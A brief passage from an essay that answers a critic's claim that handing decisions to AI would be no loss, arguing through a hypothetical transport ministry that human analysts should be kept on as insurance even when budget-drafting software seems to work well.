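Finally, the critic questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. The transport ministry's software might well draft better budgets than its analysts did. That would justify letting the software draft them, but not letting the number of analysts fall below 13. The analysts would be insurance in case the ministry had misjudged the software, and the ministry would have to pay them even in years when the software seemed to work well.
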